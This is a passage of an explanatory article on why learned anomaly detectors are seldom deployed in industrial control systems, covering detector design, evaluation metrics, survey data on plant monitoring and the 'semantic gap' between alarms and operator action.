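# Why Machine-Learning Anomaly Detectors Are Rarely Deployed in Industrial Control Systems, and the Semantic Gap Between an Alarm and an Operator's Action

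## Industrial control systems and how anomaly detectors learn from them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power distribution or car manufacture. Plants keep this equipment for up to 30 years, and adding encryption or logins to old devices can require a shutdown or new hardware. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) explains that much research has therefore gone into intrusion detection, which leaves the equipment unchanged and uses a program to watch the plant and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Many of these programs are anomaly detectors that learn normal behaviour from data and raise an alarm when behaviour departs from it.

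Researchers have published many anomaly detectors for industrial control systems, but plants seem to use few of them. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers proposing ways to detect intrusions in industrial systems. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that hundreds of proposals do very well in the laboratory but few are deployed. Deployment here means continuous use in a working plant whose staff have to answer the alarms. One proposed reason deployments are rare is the semantic gap, the missing step between a detector's output and a report that an operator can act on.

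### The control loop and its ordinary alarms

In a control loop, a sensor measures some physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker that changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. NIST, the US standards agency, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that engineers program for one part of the plant.

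Wolsing uses a water tank from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore as an example. SWaT is a scaled-down treatment plant that researchers built to stage attacks safely. A motorised valve lets water into the tank, and a pump sends it on to the next stage, with a second pump as backup. A level meter measures the height of the water in millimetres, and flow meters measure the flow in and out. The PLC opens the valve when the level is low and closes it when the tank is full enough.

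The water level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base. With the valve open, about 2.5 cubic metres an hour flow into the SWaT tank. If the base measures 2 square metres and the pump is off, the water rises by 1.25 metres an hour, or about 21 mm a minute.

The control-room operator, who runs the process and answers its alarms, enters the loop through a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the state of the process and lets the operator change set points. A server called the data historian stores past readings. According to NIST, engineers also program the control software with an acceptable range for each variable and the response to start when the variable leaves that range. For these ordinary alarms, somebody chose the limit with a particular danger in mind, such as an overflowing tank, and usually had a response in mind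 too. Wolsing mentions that crews in ships' engine rooms may face up to a hundred such alarms an hour.

### Faults, attacks and false alarms

A fault is an unintended failure or mistake, such as a worn valve, a drifting sensor or a wrong setting. An attack is a deliberate manipulation of the control system for harm or gain. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010 and was built to destroy centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Faults and attacks differ in intention, which sensor readings do not directly show.

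In Wolsing's diagram of plant behaviour, the regions for faults and malicious behaviour partly overlap because an attack can have the same effects as a fault. In his example, an attacker makes the level meter report a constant low value, so the PLC keeps the valve open and the tank slowly fills until it overflows. At first sight, this might look like a broken level meter.

Here, a false alarm is an alarm raised when there is neither a fault nor an attack. Much of the research literature defines the term differently. Lamberts and colleagues exclude faults from their survey, and Wolsing excludes them from his experiments, although he says operators may well welcome a detector that also finds faults. The usual benchmark recording labels each moment as either normal or attack, so an alarm about a real fault counts as an error.

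### Network traffic and process data

Detectors in this field mostly take one of two kinds of data. Network traffic consists of the messages that controllers, sensors, actuators and screens exchange. Process data is the time series of sensor readings and actuator states, whatever route they took. (A few detectors use data from the devices themselves instead, for example the time a PLC needs to run through its program.)

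A detector can monitor network traffic message by message. Many plants still use protocols such as Modbus, which has no built-in way to check who sent a command, so an intruder on the network can send commands. Controllers repeat the same exchanges, so a detector can learn the order of the messages or the time between them. It can then flag a flood of extra packets or a connection from a machine that has never sent commands before.

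Some attacks look ordinary at this level. An order to close a dam's floodgate is a legitimate message, but it is dangerous in flood season. A detector on process data can catch such an attack by its physical consequences, regardless of how the attacker got in. However, it cannot detect an intruder who is still exploring the network and has not yet touched the process. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, point out that most detectors cover only network traffic or only process data, and that running several in parallel leaves the plant with the problem of combining their alarms.

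The cause of an alarm can also be uncertain when a detector monitors network traffic. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant and changed only the medium that carried its messages. On one link, the average gap between packets was 46.06 milliseconds over a wire and 45.97 over a disturbed radio channel, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector that has learned the wired link's regular timing can raise an alarm at this change, but it cannot distinguish a noisy channel from an attack.

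### Training on attacks, or on normal operation only

A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. One widely used dataset comes from a miniature gas pipeline and holds 274,628 Modbus packets, about 60,000 of which belong to attacks of 35 types. A standard method such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, can learn from these examples which combinations of packet features indicate an attack. Because a person labelled the examples, the detector's output has some meaning. However, attack examples are hard to get because nobody wants to attack a running waterworks to collect them, and a detector may miss types of attack that were not in its training data.

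Most work on process data trains detectors on normal operation only. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) gives the usual justification that normal process behaviour is repetitive and correlated, and that normal data is easier to collect than a varied set of attacks. The SWaT recording, for example, covers eleven days of plant operation, with seven attack-free days for training followed by four days in which the researchers launched 36 attacks.

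A detector trained only on normal operation can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. However, it may also raise an alarm on any normal event missing from its training data, such as a cleaning cycle, a cold week or a switch to the backup pump.

### The water tank, step by step

The simplest detector of this kind is MinMax, which Wolsing and colleagues use as their introductory example. It monitors one sensor at a time and works on the tank as follows.

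1. The detector goes through the attack-free recording and finds the lowest and the highest level, say 500 mm and 800 mm. The learned range is 300 mm wide.
2. Measurements are noisy and the recording may have missed some normal states, so the detector adds a margin on each side. With a margin of 10% of the range, that is 30 mm.
3. The limits become 470 mm and 830 mm. From then on the detector compares every new reading with them and raises an alarm at anything outside.

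Someone has to choose the margin. Wolsing's published version uses half the range on each side, which would give limits of 350 mm and 950 mm. The 10% margin used here is only an illustration. A reading of 850 mm raises an alarm with the 10% margin but not with the published one.

Now the meter does report 850 mm, and the alarm goes off. At least four different events could lie behind it.

| What happened | True level | Reported level | What the plant needs |
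|---|---|---|---|
| The inlet valve has stuck open (fault) | 850 mm | 850 mm | Shut off the inflow, repair the valve |
| The level meter is broken (fault) | 650 mm | 850 mm | Disregard the reading, replace the meter |
| An attacker has falsified the reading | 650 mm | 850 mm | Disregard the reading, find the intruder |
| An attacker holds the valve open | 850 mm | 850 mm | Shut off the inflow by hand, find the intruder |

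Each case raises the same alarm, level above 830 mm, but the right response differs, and a wrong one can do damage. If the true level is 650 mm and the PLC acts on a false reading of 850 mm, it keeps the valve shut while the pump continues to draw water, and the tank runs dry. In the attack cases, the operator also has to bring in a security analyst, who investigates possible intrusions and often works in another team or company.

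The operator can sort out some of this by checking other instruments. If the level reading climbs while the inflow meter shows no water coming in, the level reading is probably wrong, because the readings no longer fit the tank's water balance. This check can distinguish a false reading from a real rise in water, but not a broken meter from a falsified one. The flow readings are also the same whether a valve has jammed open or an attacker is holding it open.

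MinMax also misses an attack that holds the reported level at 650 mm while the tank empties, because that value is within the permitted range. To catch it, a detector has to relate the level to the valve, the pumps and the elapsed time.

### From one sensor to a neural network

A neural detector trains on stretches of normal process data until it can predict what follows. In use, it compares its predictions with what the plant actually does and raises an alarm when the difference, called the reconstruction error, is too large. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rule for an anomaly as ‖X − X̂‖ > δ, where X is the observed values, X̂ is the model's values and δ is a fixed threshold. The same rule covers models that reconstruct the current stretch of data and models that forecast the next one.

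Kim, Yun and Kim (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, built a typical anomaly detector for SWaT, whose 51 sensors and actuators report once a second. A single network for the whole plant had proved inaccurate, so they trained a separate one for each stage except the last, which they left out because it has only two devices.

Each network uses a 100-second window that moves forward one second at a time. It reads the first 90 seconds and then, with the next nine as a hint, predicts every value in the last second. Subtracting the prediction from the observation gives one error per sensor or actuator. The detector combines these errors by raising each to the fourth power, adding them up and taking the fourth root, which gives most of the weight to the largest error. For errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.23,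 while the combined error is 0.50.

The detector then uses the combined error to decide whether to raise an alarm. It adds up the errors over a sliding window, after dropping the few largest as noise, and collects a series of these sums. With the settings that Kim and colleagues chose, it raises an alarm when the 90th percentile of the series is more than six times the 20th. They note that all these settings depend on the dataset. The detector found 29 of the 36 attacks.

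Kim and colleagues adopt the convention that the plant is under attack whenever the network meets a state it has never seen. Under this convention, an ordinary switch to the backup pump could count as evidence of an attack. The backup pump stayed off throughout the training recording, so the network always predicted "off" and could not learn that this pump stands in for the main one. Kim and colleagues also found that the errors in the second stage, especially those of one water-quality sensor, began to grow at a certain point and never came down again. They attribute this to too little training data and unexpected dynamics.

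Other designs differ mainly in how they set the threshold. A pump that switches on causes a brief jump in the error, so the detector in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) raises an alarm only after the error has stayed high for a minimum time. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) keeps this minimum time and also limits the choice of threshold by capping the number of false alarms in a validation recording. In *DAICS* (2020), the threshold changes with sensor noise. Engineers who look for faults use similar calculations. *Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020) describes a water purification system whose monitor subtracts a model's output from the real output and derives a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the difference. According to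 the paper, people in cyber security call this approach anomaly detection.

More capable models do not by themselves change the form of the output. Lenz and colleagues tested a detector based on a large language model with the SWaT data. For the whole plant, it needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. On single stages, it raised alarms almost constantly, except on one stage whose readings vary little. Because they could not trace the reasons behind an alarm, they could not tell true alarms from false ones.

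The cause of a missed attack is also hard to trace. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) lists the possible reasons: the learned model of normal operation may be out of date, the attack may have caused only a weak deviation, or the scoring and threshold may have failed to turn a deviation into an alarm.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers compare detectors by running them on a labelled recording and counting correct alarms, false alarms and missed attack readings. Suppose the recording has 1,000 readings, 50 of them taken during attacks. A detector raises an alarm on 60 readings, of which 40 fall within attacks (true positives) and 20 do not (false positives). It misses the other 10 attack readings (false negatives).

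- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of attack readings that the detector found: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 10) = 0.73.

Accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, is less useful here. It is 97% in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 95%.

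Narrower limits on the water tank catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms, so choosing the threshold means trading precision against recall. Wolsing and colleagues tried 10,000 settings of MinMax on the SWaT data and found that F1 dropped sharply for margins below about 30% of the learned range and changed little above that. On the example tank, a 30% margin gives limits of 410 mm and 890 mm, so the reading of 850 mm would not raise an alarm.

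A detector's score depends as much on how attacks are counted as on the threshold. Counting by readings gives long attacks more weight. Attacks in SWaT last from two minutes to nine and a half hours, so the longest counts for as much as 285 of the shortest. Wolsing tested a detector that reacts only to sudden jumps in a sensor's value. It caught 26 of the 36 attacks, but mostly for a moment at the beginning or the end, so its recall counted by readings was 0.3%. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as found even if the alarm came as late as 15 minutes after it had ended, because the plant needs time to settle. Two detectors with similar published scores may therefore behave very differently in use.

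Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the recording. The detector in the numerical example raises an alarm on 20 of 950 normal readings, about 2%. A plant that takes one reading a second produces 86,400 a day, so at the same rate about 1,800 readings would trigger an alarm on a day without any attack. Consecutive readings often belong to one long alarm, so the operator would face fewer interruptions, but every one would be a false alarm under the benchmark's definition, even if a valve really had stuck.

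## How many detectors are published and how many are in use

The most complete count of published detectors comes from a mapping study by Lamberts and colleagues, a type of literature review that uses fixed search terms so that other researchers can repeat the search. In December 2022 the team searched Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library for papers published up to the end of 2021. The search matched papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained both a term for industrial control systems and "attack detection", "anomaly detection" or "intrusion detection".

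The search returned 3,046 hits, of which 1,484 were duplicates. The team rejected 609 papers after reading titles and abstracts, which left 953. They could not obtain 13 of these and rejected another 331 after reading the full text, for example because a paper dealt with faults. That left 609 papers, coincidentally the same number as the first round of rejections. Each proposes a way to detect attacks and uses at least one dataset from an industrial system or testbed.

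The total does not quite match the number of learned anomaly detectors, because Lamberts and colleagues did not filter by technique and some of the detectors are supervised. They write that most of the papers use machine learning but do not give a percentage. Wolsing read a selection of 61 papers more closely and found neural networks or classifiers in 38% of them. Many of the others use statistics, or automata that describe the plant as a set of states and the permitted steps between them.

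Wolsing also found that separate groups had proposed the same method, one for a water plant and the other for gas distribution. Both used a Markov chain, which learns how likely each message is to follow the one before. But the search terms miss any paper that mentions only a smart grid or a water network in its title, abstract and keywords. There are certainly hundreds of published detectors, but the exact number depends on which papers and methods are counted.

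### Growth up to 2021 and afterwards

The first papers date from 2003, and only 28 had appeared by the end of 2012. Wolsing gives the yearly counts after that, and the last column shows the changes calculated from them.

| Year | New papers | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14 | +75% |
| 2014 | 26 | +86% |
| 2015 | 18 | −31% |
| 2016 | 44 | +144% |
| 2017 | 49 | +11% |
| 2018 | 69 | +41% |
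| 2019 | 106 | +54% |
| 2020 | 125 | +18% |
| 2021 | 130 | +4% |

Lamberts and colleagues report that the number of papers grew by an average of 40.9% a year from 2013 onward. This is the plain average of the eight yearly changes from 2014 to 2021, so the jump in 2016 raises it considerably. Compound growth from 14 papers to 130 comes to about 32% a year, which is still faster than at the ten leading security conferences, where the number of accepted papers grew between 7.2% and 25.5% a year over the same period.

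Lamberts and colleagues presume that Stuxnet and the later attacks on the Ukrainian power grid drew researchers to the field. They counted at least 1,109 different authors between 2019 and 2021 and concluded that growth had not yet peaked, but the yearly counts show that it had slowed sharply by then.

A comparable count for the years since 2021 does not seem to exist. Wolsing's dissertation, defended in January 2026, still uses the 609 papers. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) reports that publications rose by nearly 380% from 2019 to 2023, but it covers a neighbouring field, mostly the use of cameras to find product defects. Papers on attack detection rose by only 23% from 2019 to 2021, so the two fields may well have grown at different rates. If researchers had kept publishing 130 papers a year, as they did in 2021,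 they would have added 650 from 2022 to 2026, for a total of about 1,260.

### Three meanings of "rarely deployed"

People who say that plants rarely deploy these detectors may mean any of three things:

- Few plants monitor their control systems for attacks at all.
- Plants do monitor, but few of the monitoring products learn normal behaviour from data.
- Few of the detectors that researchers publish end up in plants.

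Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, published research detectors could go unused even if every plant bought a commercial product that learned from its data.

The semantic gap explains some cases of non-deployment better than others. It is a direct cause when a plant tries a learned detector and switches it off because nobody can interpret the alarms. A plant that has never installed any monitoring may lack money, staff or interest, and would probably still have none if detectors explained their alarms perfectly.

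### How many plants monitor

The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, has surveyed people who work in industrial security since 2017. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports the answers of 330 of them. (OT, operational technology, is a wider term for equipment that monitors or controls physical processes.) The largest named groups worked in energy (20%), information technology (16%) and government (9%). The four most common jobs were all in security, and 183 respondents said their headquarters were in the United States.

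Each answer describes an organisation, which may run one plant or dozens. Respondents probably work for organisations that employ security staff, so the survey is likely to miss small waterworks without them, and the true extent of monitoring is probably lower than the survey figures. SANS sells training and the survey's sponsor, Acronis, sells security software, so both have an interest in drawing attention to the gaps.

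Christopher asked whether organisations used detection designed for industrial control systems, and 49% said yes. Of these, 26% called their detection highly effective and 53% moderately effective. About one respondent in eight therefore had such detection and thought it highly effective.

The more widely quoted figure of one in eight comes from a separate question about visibility across the "ICS Cyber Kill Chain", a model that divides an attack into stages from the first break-in to the effect on the plant. Only 13% of respondents, about 43 people, reported full visibility. Another 42% had partial visibility with major gaps, and 31% had little or none. The question covers office networks as well as plant networks, because many attacks begin in the office. An organisation that monitored its plant closely but its office network poorly would therefore not be in the 13%.

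Christopher also asked how much of the plant the detection covered, using the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels:

| Level | Equipment | Respondents reporting full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plant-wide servers, such as the data historian | 20% |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | 10% |
| 0 and 1 | Sensors, actuators and controllers | 6% |

Remote sites such as substations and pumping stations also have little monitoring. Only 18% of respondents said that their detection covered these sites fully or largely. Dean Parsons, who teaches industrial security at SANS and runs a security firm, writes in a SANS Institute article (2025) that many facilities still have little visibility into their plant networks. He had worked that year at factories, substations, ports and other sites.

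This shortage near the process matters for detectors that use process data. Such a detector can take its readings from the historian at Level 3, where coverage is better. But if an attacker falsifies a water tank's level reading before it reaches the controller, the historian records the false value too, so the controller's and historian's copies match. To catch the falsification directly, a plant would need to monitor the sensor or its link to the controller.

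About half of the surveyed organisations with security staff have some form of industrial detection, so for this group the survey does not support the claim that few plants monitor at all. It does support the narrower claim that few monitor thoroughly and that monitoring is thinnest near the physical process.

The survey offers only indirect evidence about the reasons, because Christopher's question about obstacles to better security concerned remote access to the plant. Sixty per cent of respondents named a lack of time, budget or staff, and 46% named the limitations of old equipment. Monitoring also needs people and has to work with the same equipment, so these obstacles probably hold it back too, and neither depends on how clear an alarm is.

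Monitoring is likely to spread, since threat detection was among the top investment priorities for the following one to two years, named by 43% of respondents. In the survey, 57% of organisations had a security operations centre (a team that monitors systems for intrusions) covering either the plant alone or both plant and office. Another 23% monitored centrally without such a centre. In these organisations, the first person to see an alarm is often a security analyst, who may know little about the industrial process behind it.

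### What the law requires

Some plants have to monitor by law. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules. *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025), a shorter article on the same survey, gives three examples: the NERC CIP standards for the North American power grid, the US Transportation Security Administration's directives for pipelines, and the European Union's NIS2 directive. According to the article, such rules require owners to identify their critical systems, document access control, logging and evidence, and submit to regular audits.

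Wolsing writes that Germany requires operators of critical infrastructure to have attack detection, and that several security standards also call for it.

Neither Christopher nor Wolsing describes a requirement that detection learn from data, and a general duty to detect attacks leaves room for other methods. The standard tools in office networks, for example, compare traffic with a database of known signs of attack. A plant that installs one has installed attack detection, though Wolsing considers these tools less effective in industry because attackers often design an attack for a single plant, and its signs will not be in any database.

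The rules appear to increase spending on monitoring. Among respondents with compliance duties, 72% said the rules had led to investment in logging, monitoring and detection, the most common answer. Regulated sites in the survey had about as many incidents as others, but roughly half as many that caused financial losses or affected safety. Christopher credits the discipline that regulation imposes. But regulated organisations may also be larger and richer, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

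Legal duties could therefore make monitoring common while leaving learned detectors rare. A plant that buys a product mainly to satisfy an auditor has reason to prefer alarms that are easy to document, and a hand-written detection rule is easier to document than a threshold on a reconstruction error.

### How many monitoring products learn

No available figure shows what share of the monitoring products in use learn normal behaviour. Vendors seldom publish how their products work, so a customer may not know whether an alarm comes from a learned model or a fixed rule.

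The SANS survey does not settle the matter either, because its answer options do not separate machine-learning attack detectors from other tools. Respondents could report using "protocol-aware anomaly detection", but such a tool may have learned what is normal or may apply limits set by an engineer. Another option, custom detection logic, listed both "internal baselines" and rules as examples. A question about recent purchases combined anomaly detection based on AI or machine learning with predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a machine will need repair, so a factory that had bought software to predict bearing wear could tick that box without having any attack detection.

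The answer would also depend on what counts as learning. Suppose a product records for two weeks which machines communicate with each other, then raises an alarm at any new connection. It has learned normal behaviour from data, so it meets the definition of a learned anomaly detector. Its alarms are fairly easy to understand because they can name the two machines. A neural network that predicts 51 sensor and actuator values at once meets the same definition, but its alarms are much harder to interpret. Products of the first kind could be common and those of the second almost absent, and a survey that covered only "machine learning" in general would not reveal this.

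### How many research detectors reach plants

Researchers agree that plants have adopted few published detectors. Wolsing and colleagues said so in 2024, and Lamberts and colleagues describe a gap between current research and production-ready systems, but neither group counted deployments. The mapping study recorded the datasets and measures each paper used, not what happened to the detector afterwards. Although the number of published detectors is roughly known, nobody can calculate an adoption rate without knowing how many are in use.

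Some use of published detectors may also go unreported. A vendor can build a published idea into a product without naming the paper, and a utility has good reason to keep its intrusion detection methods private. Two thirds of the 609 papers used only private datasets, which Lamberts and colleagues did not examine further because the descriptions varied too much. Some of these datasets may come from working plants, and a few of the papers could describe trials there.

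Even so, the way researchers test their detectors makes low uptake likely. Of the 609 papers, 509 tested their detector on a single dataset, and the average was 1.3 datasets per paper. Only 33.3% used any public dataset, although the practice was becoming more common, and public datasets made up 54.7% of all datasets used in 2021. Two public datasets, the SWaT recording and the gas pipeline dataset, appear in 20.4% of all the papers. An operator of a chemical works or a car factory would find little evidence about a plant like their own.

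The equipment often differs too. Research on network traffic concentrates on the Modbus protocol, which according to Wolsing has about 10% of the market. Power grids in Europe mostly use the IEC 104 protocol, while those in the United States use DNP3. The two grids work in much the same way, but a detector written for one protocol cannot read the other's messages until someone adapts it. Wolsing notes that this work has little value as research, so academics have little reason to do it.

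Operators also can't easily try out a detector. Lamberts and colleagues found a clear reference to published program code in only 21 of the 609 papers, about 3%. Without the code, an operator would have to rebuild the detector from its description. Detectors are also hard to compare from the papers alone. On average, a paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier ones had used the same dataset and measure. Comparing scores across papers is a poor substitute, because the scores depend heavily on the scoring rules.

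Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, examined 18 earlier studies, mostly reviews, and found 83 datasets in them. Only 13 of the datasets (15.7%) contained data from real operations. The datasets contained almost no evidence from field devices, the level of the plant where the SANS respondents reported the least monitoring.

Kampourakis and colleagues also found that none of the 18 studies reported a streaming evaluation, in which a detector receives its data one moment after another, as it would in a running plant. A detector tested only on finished recordings may, for example, be too slow for live use or need future values to set its threshold. Most of the 18 studies are reviews, so individual papers may have done better.

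Plants that wanted to adopt a research detector would also have to choose one. Researchers keep publishing new detectors but rarely consider which one a given plant should deploy, which Wolsing lists among the field's five main problems. The choice depends on the attacks the plant expects, because detectors for network traffic and for process data catch different attacks. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on selecting detectors, proposes that operators share information about current threats and switch detectors accordingly. As of September 2026, this proposal had only initial results.

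Running several detectors side by side would avoid the choice, but according to Lenz and colleagues, each one needs enough training data and its own tuning. They instead tried to build a single detector for both network traffic and process data. One of its settings was the method for sorting continuous readings, such as temperatures, into a small number of categories. They compared several methods on benchmark data with labelled attacks, and the best one depended on the performance measure. A plant that has never recorded an attack would have to choose a method without any labels.

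## The semantic gap argument, premise by premise

The semantic gap argument comes from research on ordinary computer networks. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators hardly ever used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had published a great many. They compared intrusion detection with tasks in which machine learning does well, such as recommending products or filtering spam, and concluded that finding attacks is a fundamentally different and much harder task. They gave five reasons:

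- Learning algorithms are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at finding something new.
- Errors are costly. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Researchers often fail to turn a detector's output into a report that an operator can act on. Sommer and Paxson named this missing step the semantic gap.
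- Network traffic varies so much, even over short periods, that it is hard to say what is normal.
- Sound evaluation is difficult, above all because there is little public data.

The semantic gap is therefore one cause among several, and Sommer and Paxson do not treat it as the main one. They write that the primary reason for failure is that detectors must make very few errors, while the other difficulties all tend to produce more of them.

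Fourteen years later, *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024) introduced a review of work from leading security conferences. The review had found some of the same problems, including that researchers still often ignored how rare attacks are. Biggio adds that security data goes out of date very quickly because systems receive updates and attackers adapt. The first reason applies less to a plant that keeps its equipment for decades, so the argument needs to be tested again for control systems.

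Applied to a plant, the argument goes roughly like this. A detector that has learned normal operation will raise alarms at legitimate events it has never met, and the process varies enough that such events are common. Staff cannot handle many false alarms. When an alarm is correct, they still do not know whether it means a fault or an attack. Tests on benchmark recordings do not reveal these problems in advance. Some of these claims could be true without the others. Even if a plant were perfectly regular and every alarm correct, the operator might still not know what to do about one.

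### Novelty and the closed world

A spam filter learns from thousands of unwanted messages and thousands of ordinary ones, then decides which group a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector trained on normal operation has examples of only one group. To treat everything else as an attack, its designers have to make the closed-world assumption that these examples cover everything normal. Kim and colleagues made this assumption, and the SWaT backup pump that never ran during training shows how it can fail.

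How often it fails depends on the length of the recording. Suppose a plant has 20 kinds of legitimate event that each happen once a year, such as a filter replacement or a test of the emergency generator. A seven-day recording, as long as the attack-free part of the SWaT data, would contain on average 20 × 7 / 365 ≈ 0.4 of them. Each of the 19 or 20 missing events could cause a false alarm in the detector's first year. A year-long recording would contain every event once, but one example may be too few to learn from, and the plant may have changed in the meantime.

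Supervised detectors shift the difficulty to getting attack data. Wolsing and colleagues found that these detectors need a large amount of it, which plants lack. Data from elsewhere may not help much. *IPAL* (2021), which proposes detectors that work across industrial protocols, describes attacks on industrial networks as so specific that they hardly carry over from one industry to another.

An attack can also look like normal operation. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered the recordings to imitate attacks, in one case by replacing the live readings with an earlier stretch from the same plant, as an attacker might do to hide what is going on. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings,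 the best detector of each type caught fewer than 1% of the replayed readings on either process. The replayed values were normal but out of date, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar values had little to flag.

### Plants are more regular than the internet

Industrial processes repeat themselves far more than internet traffic does, which weakens the premise about variation and, to some extent, the one about novelty.

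The evidence for this regularity is good. *Anomaly detection in SCADA systems* analyses five recordings of network traffic from two water treatment facilities, a gas utility and a utility that supplies both electricity and gas. (SCADA, supervisory control and data acquisition, usually refers to control systems for equipment spread over a large area.) The set of machines exchanging messages stayed stable, and much of the traffic was periodic. Barbosa, Sadre and Pras, in *Difficulties in Modeling SCADA Traffic*, also found that SCADA traffic differs greatly from that of ordinary computer networks.

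The physical process is regular too. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes relationships between actuator states and sensor responses that stay stable as long as the plant is pursuing the same objective. In the example tank, the level rises by about 21 mm a minute whenever the valve is open and the pump is off. No comparable rule exists for the number of visitors to a website in a given minute.

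Blakely measured how steady the sodium facility was by dividing its record into 2,796 labelled segments. Of these, 96.4% were steady operation and 3.4% were transitions, but the segments differ in length, so these are not shares of time. No segment was a startup, a shutdown or a period of trouble.

These figures support the objection but also show its limit. A detector trained on this record has no example of a startup, so the next startup will be new to it. Blakely also warns against applying the results to a plant that is in transition much of the time, where simple methods that assume a steady state may not be good enough.

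Regularity can also decline when a plant modernises. Lenz and colleagues' experiment with a disturbed radio link showed that the medium alone can change the timing of messages. According to the trade press article *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* (Help Net Security), plants that move to 5G or Wi-Fi face this problem as soon as they switch on the new radios.

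So the premise about variation is considerably weaker for plants than for the internet, though rare legitimate events remain a problem. More regularity should mean fewer false alarms, but it doesn't help with the semantic gap in the same way, because even a perfectly regular plant would have worn valves and occasional intruders, and either could cause an alarm.

### How many errors a plant can afford

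Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works out how many errors an intrusion detector can make before its alarms become useless. He imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. A detector that catches both and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, so two out of three alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

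The detection rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of attacks. People easily overlook this because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which is how common attacks are. The anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson examined had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the 1 in 100,000 he considered necessary.

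A plant has far fewer attacks to find than Axelsson's installation. In this illustrative calculation, a detector makes one decision a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of its decisions during normal operation. The plant suffers one attack a year, and the detector catches it with one alarm.

1. The detector makes 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 decisions a day.
2. It raises 86,400 × 0.001, or about 86, false alarms a day.
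3. Over a year this comes to 86.4 × 365, or about 31,500, false alarms for one real one.

If it takes ten minutes to check an alarm, 86 of them take more than 14 hours a day. *Through the Eye of the PLC*, by Hadziosmanovic, Sommer and colleagues, notes that attacks on control systems remain rare overall, so even one a year is probably an overestimate for most plants. At that rate, the detector could raise only one false alarm a year if half its alarms are to be real. That is 1 in 31.5 million decisions, about 315 times as strict as Axelsson's requirement.

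At a given false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms depends on how often the detector decides. Blakely uses one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29. Some detectors judge a whole window of readings at once, so they decide less often. One neural network in Blakely's test produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that judged each reading, which at 0.1% would mean roughly one false alarm a week.

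Deciding less often delays detection, though. At the same false-positive rate per decision, a detector that decided once an hour would raise about nine false alarms a year, but the water in the example tank can rise by 1.25 metres between decisions.

False alarms also tend to come in runs. If each run lasted 20 seconds, the detector that decides every second would interrupt the operator about four times a day instead of 86, but that is still nearly 1,600 times a year for one attack.

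Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms people tolerate in computer security, so he turned to studies of process automation in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have completely lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. Because this evidence comes from plant control, the premise that errors have serious consequences carries over to control systems better than the other premises do.

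Checking alarms is also hard to automate. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how control-room operators respond to alarms, recovery from alarms about safety or load is typically not automated because the possible causes are so varied. A person has to find the cause first, which takes longer when the alarm contains only a score.

### A located part is not a cause

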